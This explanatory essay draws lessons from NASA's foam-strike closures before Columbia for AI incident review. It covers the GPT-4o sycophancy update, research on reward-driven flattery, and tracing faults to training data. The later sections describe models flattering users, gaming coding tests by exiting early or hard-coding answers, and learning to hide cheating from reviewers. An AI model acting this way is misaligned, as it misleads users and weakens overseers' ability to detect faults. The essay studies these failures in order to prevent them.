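| STS-50, June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Closed it twice, under two different labels |
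| STS-52, October 1992 | An 8 by 4 inch corner | Filed no report, because nobody noticed |
| STS-62, March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Filed no report, because nobody noticed |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Declined to call it an anomaly and ordered a study |

After STS-7, the managers of the Orbiter Project told the next flight readiness review that workers had repaired the orbiter's heat shield, and NASA closed the anomaly on that basis. The closure documents detailed the repairs, but the papers for the review did not mention correcting the foam. The fault was on the tank, which was another project's responsibility, so the Orbiter managers could truthfully say that their part of the vehicle was ready to fly.

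The 1990 closure was better, because engineers at least tried to address a cause. They suspected that gas trapped in voids under the foam was building up pressure and popping pieces off, so they poked small holes in the nearby foam to let it escape. But nobody had established that trapped gas was the mechanism. NASA was still studying the theory in 2003, and the Board's experiments suggested that other mechanisms might be at work. When the ramp lost foam again in 1992, NASA could have counted that against the theory, but instead blamed "inadequate venting" in its hazard report.

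STS-50 came back with the largest area of tile damage in the Shuttle's history. Two days before the next flight, the office responsible for integrating the vehicle's parts closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted flight risk". The External Tank Project closed a separate report on the same event, reasoning that foam loss was "not considered a flight or safety issue". The two offices closed their reports even though they disagreed about whether the foam was dangerous.

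NASA sometimes changed the part it blamed. In December 1988, debris knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis on STS-27R, and the mission's commander later said that the skin might have burned through without the thick aluminum plate that happened to be underneath. Investigators traced the debris to the nose cap of a booster, and NASA closed the anomaly because later boosters would use an improved material there. The investigators also recommended that the program look for ways to eliminate sources of debris in general and keep better records of tile damage, but NASA closed the anomaly without improving the records.

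### Four labels and what they required

NASA had written definitions for the main labels that its reviewers used.

- "In family" meant a reportable problem that NASA had experienced before, analyzed and understood.
- "Out of family" meant performance outside the expected range, or something NASA had not experienced before.
- "Accepted risk" meant a known and understood threat that NASA could not completely eliminate, arising from circumstances it considered unlikely to recur.
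- "No safety-of-flight issue" meant a known and understood circumstance that posed no threat to the crew or vehicle.

Under a strict reading of these definitions, NASA could not give the foam a reassuring label. Every label except "out of family" required NASA to understand the problem, and the Board found that NASA did not fully understand why foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's compilation of its findings. An accepted risk also had to be unlikely to recur, and foam came off on nearly every flight. However, the full definition of "in family" also allowed performance outside the limits if it had happened before and a manager in the program approved it.

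The labels also call for different work. Anyone who accepts a risk should estimate its size and check whether it has grown, which is unnecessary for a problem that poses no threat. Over time NASA came to use the two labels almost interchangeably, and foam became a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair to finish between a landing and the next launch. The Board's chronology dates that description to STS-35, in December 1990. In March 1992 NASA launched a mission for the first time while the previous flight's foam anomaly was still open, and in 1993 it closed two more foam anomalies as "in family".

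STS-87, which launched in November 1997, returned with 109 hits larger than an inch. NASA classed the damage as "out of family", meaning outside the expected range, and looked for a cause. Engineers traced the unusual shedding to a new gas used in making the foam. Over the next nine missions they thinned the foam on the affected panels and added vent holes, but foam came off on all nine. After the tenth mission, reviewers closed the anomaly because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". According to the Board, it had fallen only to the level of earlier flights. The requirement still allowed no debris, but reviewers were now comparing each flight with the usual amount.

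NASA could have made a more defensible case for accepting the risk. In a 1990 study, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that tile failure would destroy an orbiter on about 1 mission in 1,000, with debris responsible for roughly 40 percent of that risk. A reviewer could have written down such an estimate and checked whether each new strike was consistent with it. The estimate would not have covered the damage to Columbia, because the study was about the tiles and the foam broke a reinforced carbon panel on the wing's leading edge. But people could have criticized an explicit estimate. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the Shuttle's safety staff instead "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support".

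### A study due after two more flights

The piece of foam that came off STS-112 hit a booster and gouged its insulation about 3 inches deep. The engineers who reviewed the launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every other bipod foam loss it knew about. The program's control board refused and instead gave the External Tank Project an "action" to find the root cause and propose a correction.

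NASA had to resolve an anomaly before the next launch, while an action to find the root cause only had a due date, even though it sounds more serious than another anomaly. This action was due on December 5, after the next mission, STS-113, which NASA had scheduled for November 10. Managers later moved the due date until after STS-107 as well. Because the loss was officially an action, program rules did not require the readiness review for STS-107 to discuss it, and the documents for that review contain no mention of it.

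A rough calculation gives the chance of another bipod foam loss during the delay. NASA then knew of four such losses, and 71 flights before STS-107 had adequate images. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in the next two flights was 1 − (67/71)², or about 11 percent. Including the losses that NASA had overlooked and the one on STS-107 itself raises the estimate to about 18 percent. The chance of a disaster was much lower, because most losses did no serious harm, but NASA had just asked someone to find out why the losses were happening.

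Managers discussed the foam at the review for STS-113 on October 31. Jerry Smelser, who managed the tank project, presented the reasons for flying. Two rested on the incorrect claim that nothing relevant about the ramp had changed for many flights. Others were irrelevant, such as the long experience of the workers who applied the foam. He also reported that the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights", which, as the Board remarked, meant that it was just as high.

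NASA's head of safety questioned the briefing, and the participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" rather than "no safety-of-flight issue." The new label was more accurate, but nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard report. The Board suspected that the schedule had influenced the managers. A long delay to STS-113 would have kept a space station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit and jeopardized a station launch date that NASA's leadership was determined to meet.

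### The strike on Columbia

Engineers saw the January 2003 strike on launch film the next day, and the contractor classed it as "out of family", meaning outside the expected range or past experience. No mission manager took charge of the team that formed to assess the damage. The team used a model called Crater, which engineers had validated on debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The piece that struck Columbia was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles, but the engineers discounted this, partly because the model had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces.

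The engineers badly wanted the military to photograph the wing. NASA and its contractors made three requests, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, stopped the effort after finding nobody who claimed a formal "requirement" for pictures. The engineers needed the photographs to prove that there was such a requirement.

Ham had attended the October review. On January 21 she reread its rationale for flying and wrote in an email that it "was lousy then and still is", although the Board concluded that she was thinking mainly about the next launch. Three days later a manager summarized the team's analysis for her. She asked whether the damage would be "a turnaround issue only", and he said it would.

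The old label was only partly to blame, because the assessment team had also concluded that its analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, while stressing how uncertain that analysis was. But anyone arguing that foam was dangerous would have had to contradict a conclusion that many of the same managers had approved one mission earlier. The Board thought a rescue by Atlantis would have been conceivable, though very difficult, if NASA had established within the first week that the damage was catastrophic.

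### What the cameras did to the count

Five of the seven known bipod losses happened on Columbia, which had flown only 28 of the 113 missions. This looked like a fault peculiar to one orbiter. The Board nearly criticized NASA for failing to notice it, but then checked how often NASA had usable pictures of the ramp.

| Orbiter | Missions | Missions with images of the bipod | Known losses |
|---|---|---|---|
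| Columbia | 28 | 26 | 5 |
| Challenger | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Endeavour | 19 | 12 | 0 |
| Atlantis | 26 | 14 | 1 |
| Discovery | 30 | 14 | 0 |

The Board concluded that Columbia's apparent excess of foam losses was probably an effect of the cameras. Before the Challenger accident, only Columbia and Challenger carried cameras that photographed the tank after it separated. The figures partly support this conclusion. If seven losses fell at random among all 113 missions, Columbia would have five or more of them about 1 time in 100. If they fell at random among only the missions with images, the chance would be about 1 in 20. That is still somewhat unlikely, and the early difference in cameras can't fully explain it, since all five of Columbia's losses date from 1990 or later. But 1 in 20 is weak evidence of a fault specific to Columbia, particularly when people calculated the odds only after noticing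 the pattern.

Before STS-113, NASA's headquarters safety office made the opposite error. It put the chance of no foam loss from the same area at 99 percent, based on 61 flights. The calculation left out the three losses from 1983 to 1992, pooled the left ramp with the right one, where no one had ever seen foam loss, and counted flights without pictures as flights without losses. The 99 percent may have come from dividing one loss by two ramps on each of 61 flights, which gives a 0.8 percent chance of loss. The Board estimated the chance of loss from the left ramp at about 10 percent per flight.

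NASA had images of the foam losses on STS-52 and STS-62 for years but found the losses only when the Board ordered a search. In a briefing published by SpaceRef, an investigator said that people rewatching old footage had found another possible loss, on STS-51F, which is not among the final seven. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Board's view that managers' definitions of risk "might have been reversed" before both Shuttle accidents if certain signals, including trend analysis, had not been missing.

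An AI developer's incident count has the same weakness. A product whose conversations nobody reviews will have a clean record, and a team that improves its monitoring will probably report more failures the next month. To compare two products or periods, a reviewer has to divide the number of failures found by the number of conversations checked, and ask whether the checks were equally good.

### A closure test

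The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that when investigators look no further than a technical flaw and an individual's mistake, the resulting corrections lead to another mistake, "the belief that the problem is solved". Four questions can help a reviewer avoid this mistake when someone proposes to close a spacecraft or chatbot incident.

1. What did the organization repair? The reviewer should list the damage and the fault separately. Replacing tiles repaired the damage from STS-7. Apologizing to users and correcting the harmful answers would do the same for a chatbot.
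2. What evidence shows that the cause is gone? A plausible theory and a matching change are not enough, as the vent holes showed. NASA later removed the bipod ramps, which was a much more serious repair, yet Flight International reported that two large pieces of foam then came off the same area on a flight by Discovery. Here too, the comparison should be with the original requirement.
3. Did the label change, and what new evidence justified the change? If a safety incident has become a "known issue" or a quality problem without any new test or analysis, the reviewer should restore the old label.
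4. Who carries the risk while the study runs? After STS-112 it was the crews of the next two missions. For an AI product it is usually the users. The study should be due before they face the risk again. If the date slips, someone with the authority to stop should have to decide afresh whether to continue.

An organization may have good reasons to keep operating without satisfactory answers to the second and fourth questions. In that case it can record the damage as repaired and the cause as open, with a named owner and a date, so the next review has to discuss it.

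## Tracing a model's failure to its training: the GPT-4o sycophancy update

NASA closed foam reports based on unconfirmed theories. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI published a theory of the cause about a week later. The theory is plausible, and considerable research supports the general idea, but OpenAI called it an "early assessment". The strength of the evidence matters because a developer who misidentifies the cause will change the wrong part of the training.

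### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In its first account, OpenAI described the update as an adjustment to the model's default personality, meant to make it feel "more intuitive and effective". The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it.

Users noticed anyway, and Willison picked out an example from Reddit in which GPT-4o called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and, according to the user, recommended putting $30,000 into it. In its second account, published on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health, at a time when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

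Staff watched the early feedback for two days and decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly, and spread Monday's rollback over about a day to keep the service stable.

Willison suspected that the Sunday edit removed the instruction "Try to match the user's vibe", though OpenAI had not confirmed this when he wrote. If he was right, the edit was more than a symptom patch, because it removed one cause of the flattery. The model's own tendency to flatter remained until the rollback.

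### What the reviewers knew before the launch

The April update combined several separately tested changes, and the finished model went through OpenAI's usual reviews.

| Review | What staff looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on math, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, including on behavior |
| Expert testing | Long hands-on conversations with the model | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
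| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers in high-stakes situations such as questions about suicide | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model |

The automated tests and the A/B test had gone well, but a few experts were uneasy about the model. OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the tests over the people who had talked to the model.

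The A/B test was also weak evidence because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had partly trained the model on. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the test, so the test could not independently check whether the new reward had made the model better or only more pleasing. The test also measured people's immediate reactions, but someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may not regret it until much later.

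The testers' position somewhat resembled that of the Thiokol engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, because both groups had a worry to set against a record of success. But the engineers had named the part they expected to fail, while some of the testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. The episode also lacks the long series of accepted warnings that Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, discouraged it. Researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not turned their work into a release test. This is good evidence that OpenAI had a standard but nobody was measuring whether the model met it. Neither account compares the sycophancy of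 successive updates, so the episode is not evidence that the company had gradually come to accept more flattery.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgment. It would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It would also improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and publish known limitations with each incremental update.

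All of these promises concern catching or explaining a bad update. OpenAI made most of its promises about training in the first account, where it wrote that it would refine its "core training techniques" and revise its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It gave no numbers for either, so it is hard for outsiders to check whether it followed through.

### How added rewards can let flattery win

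According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, used fresher training data, and altered the use of memory, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had until then kept sycophancy in check. The new signal sometimes worked against the primary one because users sometimes give higher ratings to agreeable answers.

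As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose a user says he will quit his job tonight to start an untested business. A frank answer suggests trying the idea out first, while a flattering one praises his courage. The primary signal scores the frank answer 0.80 and the flattering answer 0.60. A new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings scores them 0.50 and 0.90. A second new signal, which measures how well an answer fits stored memories of the user, scores them 0.50 and 0.80. The developer multiplies each new score by 0.4 and adds it to the primary score.

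| Signals in use (invented numbers) | Frank answer | Flattering answer | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Primary and thumbs | 1.00 | 0.96 | 14% |
| Primary and memory | 1.00 | 0.92 | 10% |
| All three | 1.20 | 1.28 | 36% |

With either new signal alone, the frank answer still wins. With both, the flattering answer wins, although nobody has touched the primary signal or its weight. The primary signal still favors frankness by 0.20, but the two new ones favor flattery by 0.16 and 0.12, which adds up to 0.28. (OpenAI did not say whether its memory change involved a reward, so the second signal is there only for illustration.)

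The last column uses a standard idealized formula for this kind of training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to analyze reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In their formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimizes. If the model started out flattering 20 percent of the time, the odds of a flattering answer were 1 to 4. With all three signals and β = 10, the new odds are

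(1/4) × e^(10 × 0.08) ≈ 0.56, or about 36 percent.

With β = 30, the same rewards would produce flattery about 73 percent of the time, so a slightly higher reward can change behavior a lot.

The example also suggests how a developer could miss the problem when testing changes separately. Adding the thumbs signal alone raises the rate of flattery from 3 to 14 percent, but the frank answer stays ahead and the model still flatters less than it did before reinforcement learning. A developer who measured the rate of flattery would notice the increase, but might miss it by checking only overall quality.

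Shapira and colleagues prove that, under this formula, training makes a model agree more with a user's false belief exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(βr) than the correcting ones. With weak optimization, agreement increases if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With strong optimization, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can increase agreement even if the correcting answers have a higher average reward.

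They also looked for such rewards in practice. They took factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and fell on the rest. This is good evidence that the mechanism works as described, but they did not test the rewards OpenAI used for GPT-4o.

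### What OpenAI established and what it inferred

The rollback is the strongest evidence in OpenAI's accounts. The previous version gave more balanced answers, so something in the update very probably caused the sycophancy. But a rollback removes every change at once, so it can't show which of them mattered.

OpenAI hedged the rest of its explanation. It said that each change "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. OpenAI did not publish its reward weights, sycophancy rates from before and after the update, or results from a version trained without one of the changes.

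The two accounts also differ about the thumbs ratings. In the first, OpenAI described them as one of the signals it used to teach its models. In the second, it called them an "additional reward signal" that the update introduced. Willison was surprised that this seemed to be the first time the ratings had influenced the model in this way, since OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both descriptions could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings less directly. If the ratings were entirely new to the reward, OpenAI could fix the problem by removing them and returning to its earlier training method, but if it had already used them in some form, it would have to work out how much influence was too much.

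### What earlier research predicted

Anthropic researchers had published evidence for part of this explanation 18 months before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also tended to prefer truthful answers.

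Optimizing answers for such preferences had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2, a model that scores answers according to learned preferences. Some kinds of sycophancy decreased when they picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so the researchers thought its earlier training had probably contributed too.

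OpenAI could therefore have known in 2025 that rewarding approval might encourage flattery, but not how much flattery a particular reward would produce. Later work makes the simple explanation that people prefer flattery look weaker. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in the dataset that Sharma's group used, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a third dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

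But some differences are much larger than the averages. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference for agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in the first dataset and minus 2.3 in the third. Chatbot Arena is probably the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because the person judging the answers also wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement makes rewards more sycophantic, since people with a mistaken belief are likely to favor answers that agree with it. The Chatbot Arena figure fits their conjecture, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

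Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested something close to OpenAI's suspicion about memory by giving 14 models a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user just before that user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This suggests that memory can increase sycophancy without any change to the reward. However, the profiles were artificial, and ChatGPT's real memories may be patchier or less relevant to the question.

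In a third experiment, the researchers found that a reward could encourage sycophancy even without user ratings. They had an AI judge score a small model's answers for qualities such as supportiveness, and the judge's written criteria sometimes equated support with agreement. After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than models rewarded for the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to have this effect. When they tested 20 random qualities, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. Removing thumbs ratings from a reward would therefore not guarantee that the remaining signals didn't encourage sycophancy.

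### How a developer could confirm the cause

The most direct test is to train the update again without one of the changes and measure sycophancy in the resulting model. In the invented example, removing either new signal would make the frank answer score higher again, so both signals would count as causes. Three changes, each present or absent, give eight combinations, and OpenAI listed more than three changes. A developer could save money by leaving out one suspected change at a time and testing combinations only where the results were unclear.

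Retraining a model only once may still give a misleading result, because training involves chance. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a small model's planted habit of producing one made-up word whenever it saw another. Three training runs with identical settings produced the habit on 100, 40 and 70 percent of test prompts. If a developer removed one training ingredient and saw the rate fall from 100 to 40 percent, the ingredient would look very important, even though chance alone could explain the drop. The developer would need to train each version several times to know how much variation to expect.

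Comparing saved copies of the model from different points in training takes fewer resources and narrows the search. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) did this with OLMo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The researchers asked the model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then challenged each answer in 11 ways. After supervised training on example answers, the model gave up its correct answer 12 percent of the time. After the next stage, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the rate was 32 percent, and it stayed about the same through the last stage.

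Blank and colleagues then found that about half of the data was most responsible for the sycophancy. In that half, a large model had written every preferred answer and a much smaller one had written every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on that half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35 percent. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6 percent. Since the prompts and answers were the same in both cases, this is very strong evidence that the direction of the preference caused the behavior.

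Yet the problem would have been hard to spot by reading the data. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model accepting a wrong claim. The researchers also used an attribution method to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to the behavior, but removing up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked ones barely helped. The model had apparently learned from a slight but consistent difference between the two writers, spread over the whole dataset. If something similar happened with GPT-4o, deleting the most flattering thumbs-up conversations would not have fixed it.

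Other faults are more concentrated. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied an earlier model, OLMo 2, which sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction such as a word limit. They recorded how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then searched 378,341 preference pairs for similar differences between the preferred and rejected answers. Many of the top-ranked pairs were plainly mislabeled, with the harmful answer marked as the better one. (A related technique, persona vectors, monitors traits that researchers have chosen in advance, whereas Xiao and Aranguri could also look for faults nobody had thought of.)

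They checked the ranking by retraining. The original model complied on 7.6 percent of attempts. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut this to 2.9 percent, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.7 percent. Swapping the labels on the highest-ranked pairs cut it to 1.7 percent, but swapping random labels also cut it to 5.0 percent, so some of that improvement had little to do with which pairs were chosen. Removing all the data from four over-represented source models worked best, cutting the rate to 1.2 percent. The study covers one fault in one family of models, and it is most useful as a guide for its comparison with random changes, without which a developer can't tell whether an attribution method has found the cause or whether almost any change to the data would have helped.

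Tracing a failure is harder in reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI blamed, because the model keeps generating new answers as it changes, whereas the two OLMo studies worked with fixed preference data. In his experiment with the made-up words, Nautiyal knew which rewarded answers had strengthened the habit, so he could check whether attribution methods found them. The methods were over four times as accurate as chance, but ranking the training steps by the size of their updates, without any information about the habit, did about as well and beat the best attribution method in two of the three runs. When he tried to pick out individual answers, the results changed from run to run.

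Retraining without the rewarded answers gave a much clearer result. In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, it reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers had no effect. This was one independent researcher's work on a small model with an artificial habit, so attribution may work better in other settings. For now, developers should treat an attribution score from reinforcement learning as a suggestion about what to leave out of the next training run.

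Outsiders could not run any of these tests on GPT-4o, because they would need its training data, rewards and intermediate versions. Xiao and Aranguri chose OLMo because it was the only recent, competitive open model whose developers had released what the tests required.

### The goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a much sillier fault in more detail. OpenAI's models had begun filling their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and staff checked its answers for verbal tics. They included "goblin" in the check because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. OpenAI was not especially alarmed, and it identified the cause only after the habit had become more obvious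 in GPT-5.4.

The first clue was that goblin mentions were concentrated in one ChatGPT personality. "Nerdy", which users could select, accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. This did not establish that training was the cause, because the personality's system prompt asked for playful language and could have produced some goblin mentions by itself.

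Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for answers with those words. They also tracked the words through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only with the prompt.

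OpenAI thinks the habit spread because developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. A reward for playfulness makes goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers become examples for later training, and the model learns to mention goblins in other situations too. A search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

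This is better evidence than OpenAI published for GPT-4o, because staff examined the suspected reward directly and measured the behavior during training. Their problem was also easier, because a program can count mentions of goblins, while counting sycophantic answers requires someone to judge whether the user deserved agreement. The goblins were also concentrated in one personality, and staff could delay the investigation for months without much harm.

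OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the Nerdy reward. It removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so the effect of each change alone is unclear. Goblin mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 fell after the company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, but that removed the setting where goblins were most common without changing the model itself.

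GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause of the goblin mentions. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, which is consistent with the idea that the behavior had spread through the training data. Employees testing it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures. OpenAI also published a command for running Codex without that instruction.

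## Choosing a fix: prompts, filters, added training or a changed reward

The choice of fix hardly matters for a harmless habit like the goblins, but when a model encourages delusions or cheats on its work, the developer has to know how broadly each fix applies and what could bring the failure back.

| Fix | Rough speed | Reach | Common side effects | What can bring the failure back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
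| Prompt edit | Hours | Conversations that use the prompt | Changes in tone or behavior elsewhere | A later edit, or a long conversation that outweighs the instruction |
| Filter or product limit | Hours for a limit, longer for a new classifier | Whatever the rule recognizes | Blocks some harmless uses | Wording or a route that the rule does not cover |
| Rollback | About a day, if a good earlier version exists | Everyone using the withdrawn version | Loses the update's improvements | The next update, if the developer builds it the same way |
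| Extra training on failing cases | Days to weeks | Situations like the new examples, and sometimes many others | Can weaken other skills or worsen another fault | Situations unlike the examples, or later training |
| Changed reward or data | Weeks or more | Everything that the reward or data taught | Can disturb behavior that was fine | Another reward or dataset that teaches the same thing |

Extra training is the hardest of these fixes to judge. The model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble the new examples, yet the training looks like a repair because it changes the model itself.

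### When a patch is enough for now

A symptom patch is justified when harm is under way or imminent, the developer can undo the patch, and someone is assigned to fix the cause by a set date. OpenAI's Sunday-night prompt edit in April 2025 met the first two conditions, and the rollback followed within a day.

An emergency patch should be easy to undo, partly because a rushed change may do harm of its own and partly because nobody can trace a failure they can no longer reproduce. The developer should therefore save the unpatched model, its prompt and the failing conversations before changing anything. A prompt edit is easier to undo than a hurried round of extra training, which later versions of the model will build on, and in that respect it is the better emergency fix.

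A patch has become the whole response when nobody runs the model without it anymore. The complaint count then measures how well the patch works, and the team doesn't know how often the model would fail without it. The team can find out with little effort by removing the patch in a test environment every few weeks and measuring the failure rate again. If the rate is the same as on the day of the incident, the cause is still there, however few complaints come in. A second patch for the same failure is another bad sign, particularly if its author did not know about the first.

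Some patches should stay in place. A developer may be unable to remove a model's knowledge of how to make a poison without damaging its knowledge of chemistry, so a filter on answers that explain how to make it could be permanent. The developer should record the remaining fault as an accepted risk and estimate how often the filter misses such answers, instead of calling the fault fixed.

### The argument that patching breeds hidden failures

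Some alignment researchers think repeated patching leaves some failures unfixed and, worse, favors the ones people are least likely to notice. An early source is *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. If a system picks whatever option scores best and its developer penalizes one bad option, the system may switch to the most similar option that avoids the penalty. For example, a coding model can pass tests without solving the problem by making the program exit before the tests run. If the developer penalizes early exits, the model may start writing the expected answers directly into the code.

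Another copy of the entry, *nearest unblocked*, explains why this would keep happening. People's idea of a "bad" way to reach a goal is too complicated to convey in one instruction, several patches or a set of labeled examples. Each time the system gains new options, some of them will be ones the developer has not ruled out.

So far this predicts only that failures will change form, and the new ones could be as obvious as the old. Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) gives a reason to expect them to become harder to see. Cotra considered a powerful model trained by human feedback on many kinds of tasks. Human raters make mistakes, so a model that works out what they will reward can receive more reward than one that is always honest. Penalizing the dishonesty that raters catch does not remove the advantage of the dishonesty they miss. Cotra was describing what she expected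 if developers took no specific countermeasures.

Paul Christiano imagined the same process across a whole society in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). People respond sensibly to each failure by measuring AI systems' behavior better and rewarding them accordingly. This works for a long time, but AI systems do a growing share of the work and eventually can deceive all the sensors that people rely on. This was not Christiano's main forecast. He expected alignment to be easier than in the story, society to be less competent and the outcome to be better, and he placed the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

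*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026), from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes the strongest version of the claim. It argues that a reward can express a rule only as a penalty for breaking it, and developers can apply the penalty only when they notice a violation. Training therefore cannot favor a model that always complies over one that complies only when developers would notice a violation.

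An invented example shows what must be true for the argument to hold. A coding test gives full marks, 1.0, to any program that cheats, while honest attempts average 0.8 because some fail. The model cheats in 10 percent of its answers. Nearly all of these cheats are visible ones, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time; they catch hidden cheats 10 percent of the time. The developer now subtracts 1.0 from the score whenever a reviewer catches a cheat. The last column uses the formula from the GPT-4o example, again with β = 10.

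| Answer (invented numbers) | Share before | Average reward with the penalty | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90% | 0.80 | 97.1% |
| Visible cheat | 9% | 0.10 | About 0.01% |
| Hidden cheat | 1% | 0.90 | 2.9% |

Reviewers used to catch cheating in 8.2 percent of answers and now catch it in 0.3 percent, so the problem looks 27 times smaller to the developer. But actual cheating has fallen by a factor of only 3.4, and hidden cheating has almost tripled.

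The result depends on what share of hidden cheats the reviewers catch. If they caught 30 percent, the average reward for hidden cheating would be 0.70, which is less than for honest work, and its share would fall to 0.4 percent. The break-even detection rate is 20 percent, because an undetected cheat earns 0.2 more than honest work and getting caught lowers the reward by 1.0. If the developer instead repaired the test so that no cheat earned anything, both kinds of cheating would almost disappear, however many the reviewers caught.

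### Where the argument holds

The argument applies only to patches that work through training or some other form of selection. An edited prompt or an output filter doesn't change the model's weights, so by itself it can't teach the model to hide anything. The pressure to hide returns if the developer trains the model against the filter, or builds several versions and releases the one that triggers the filter least often.

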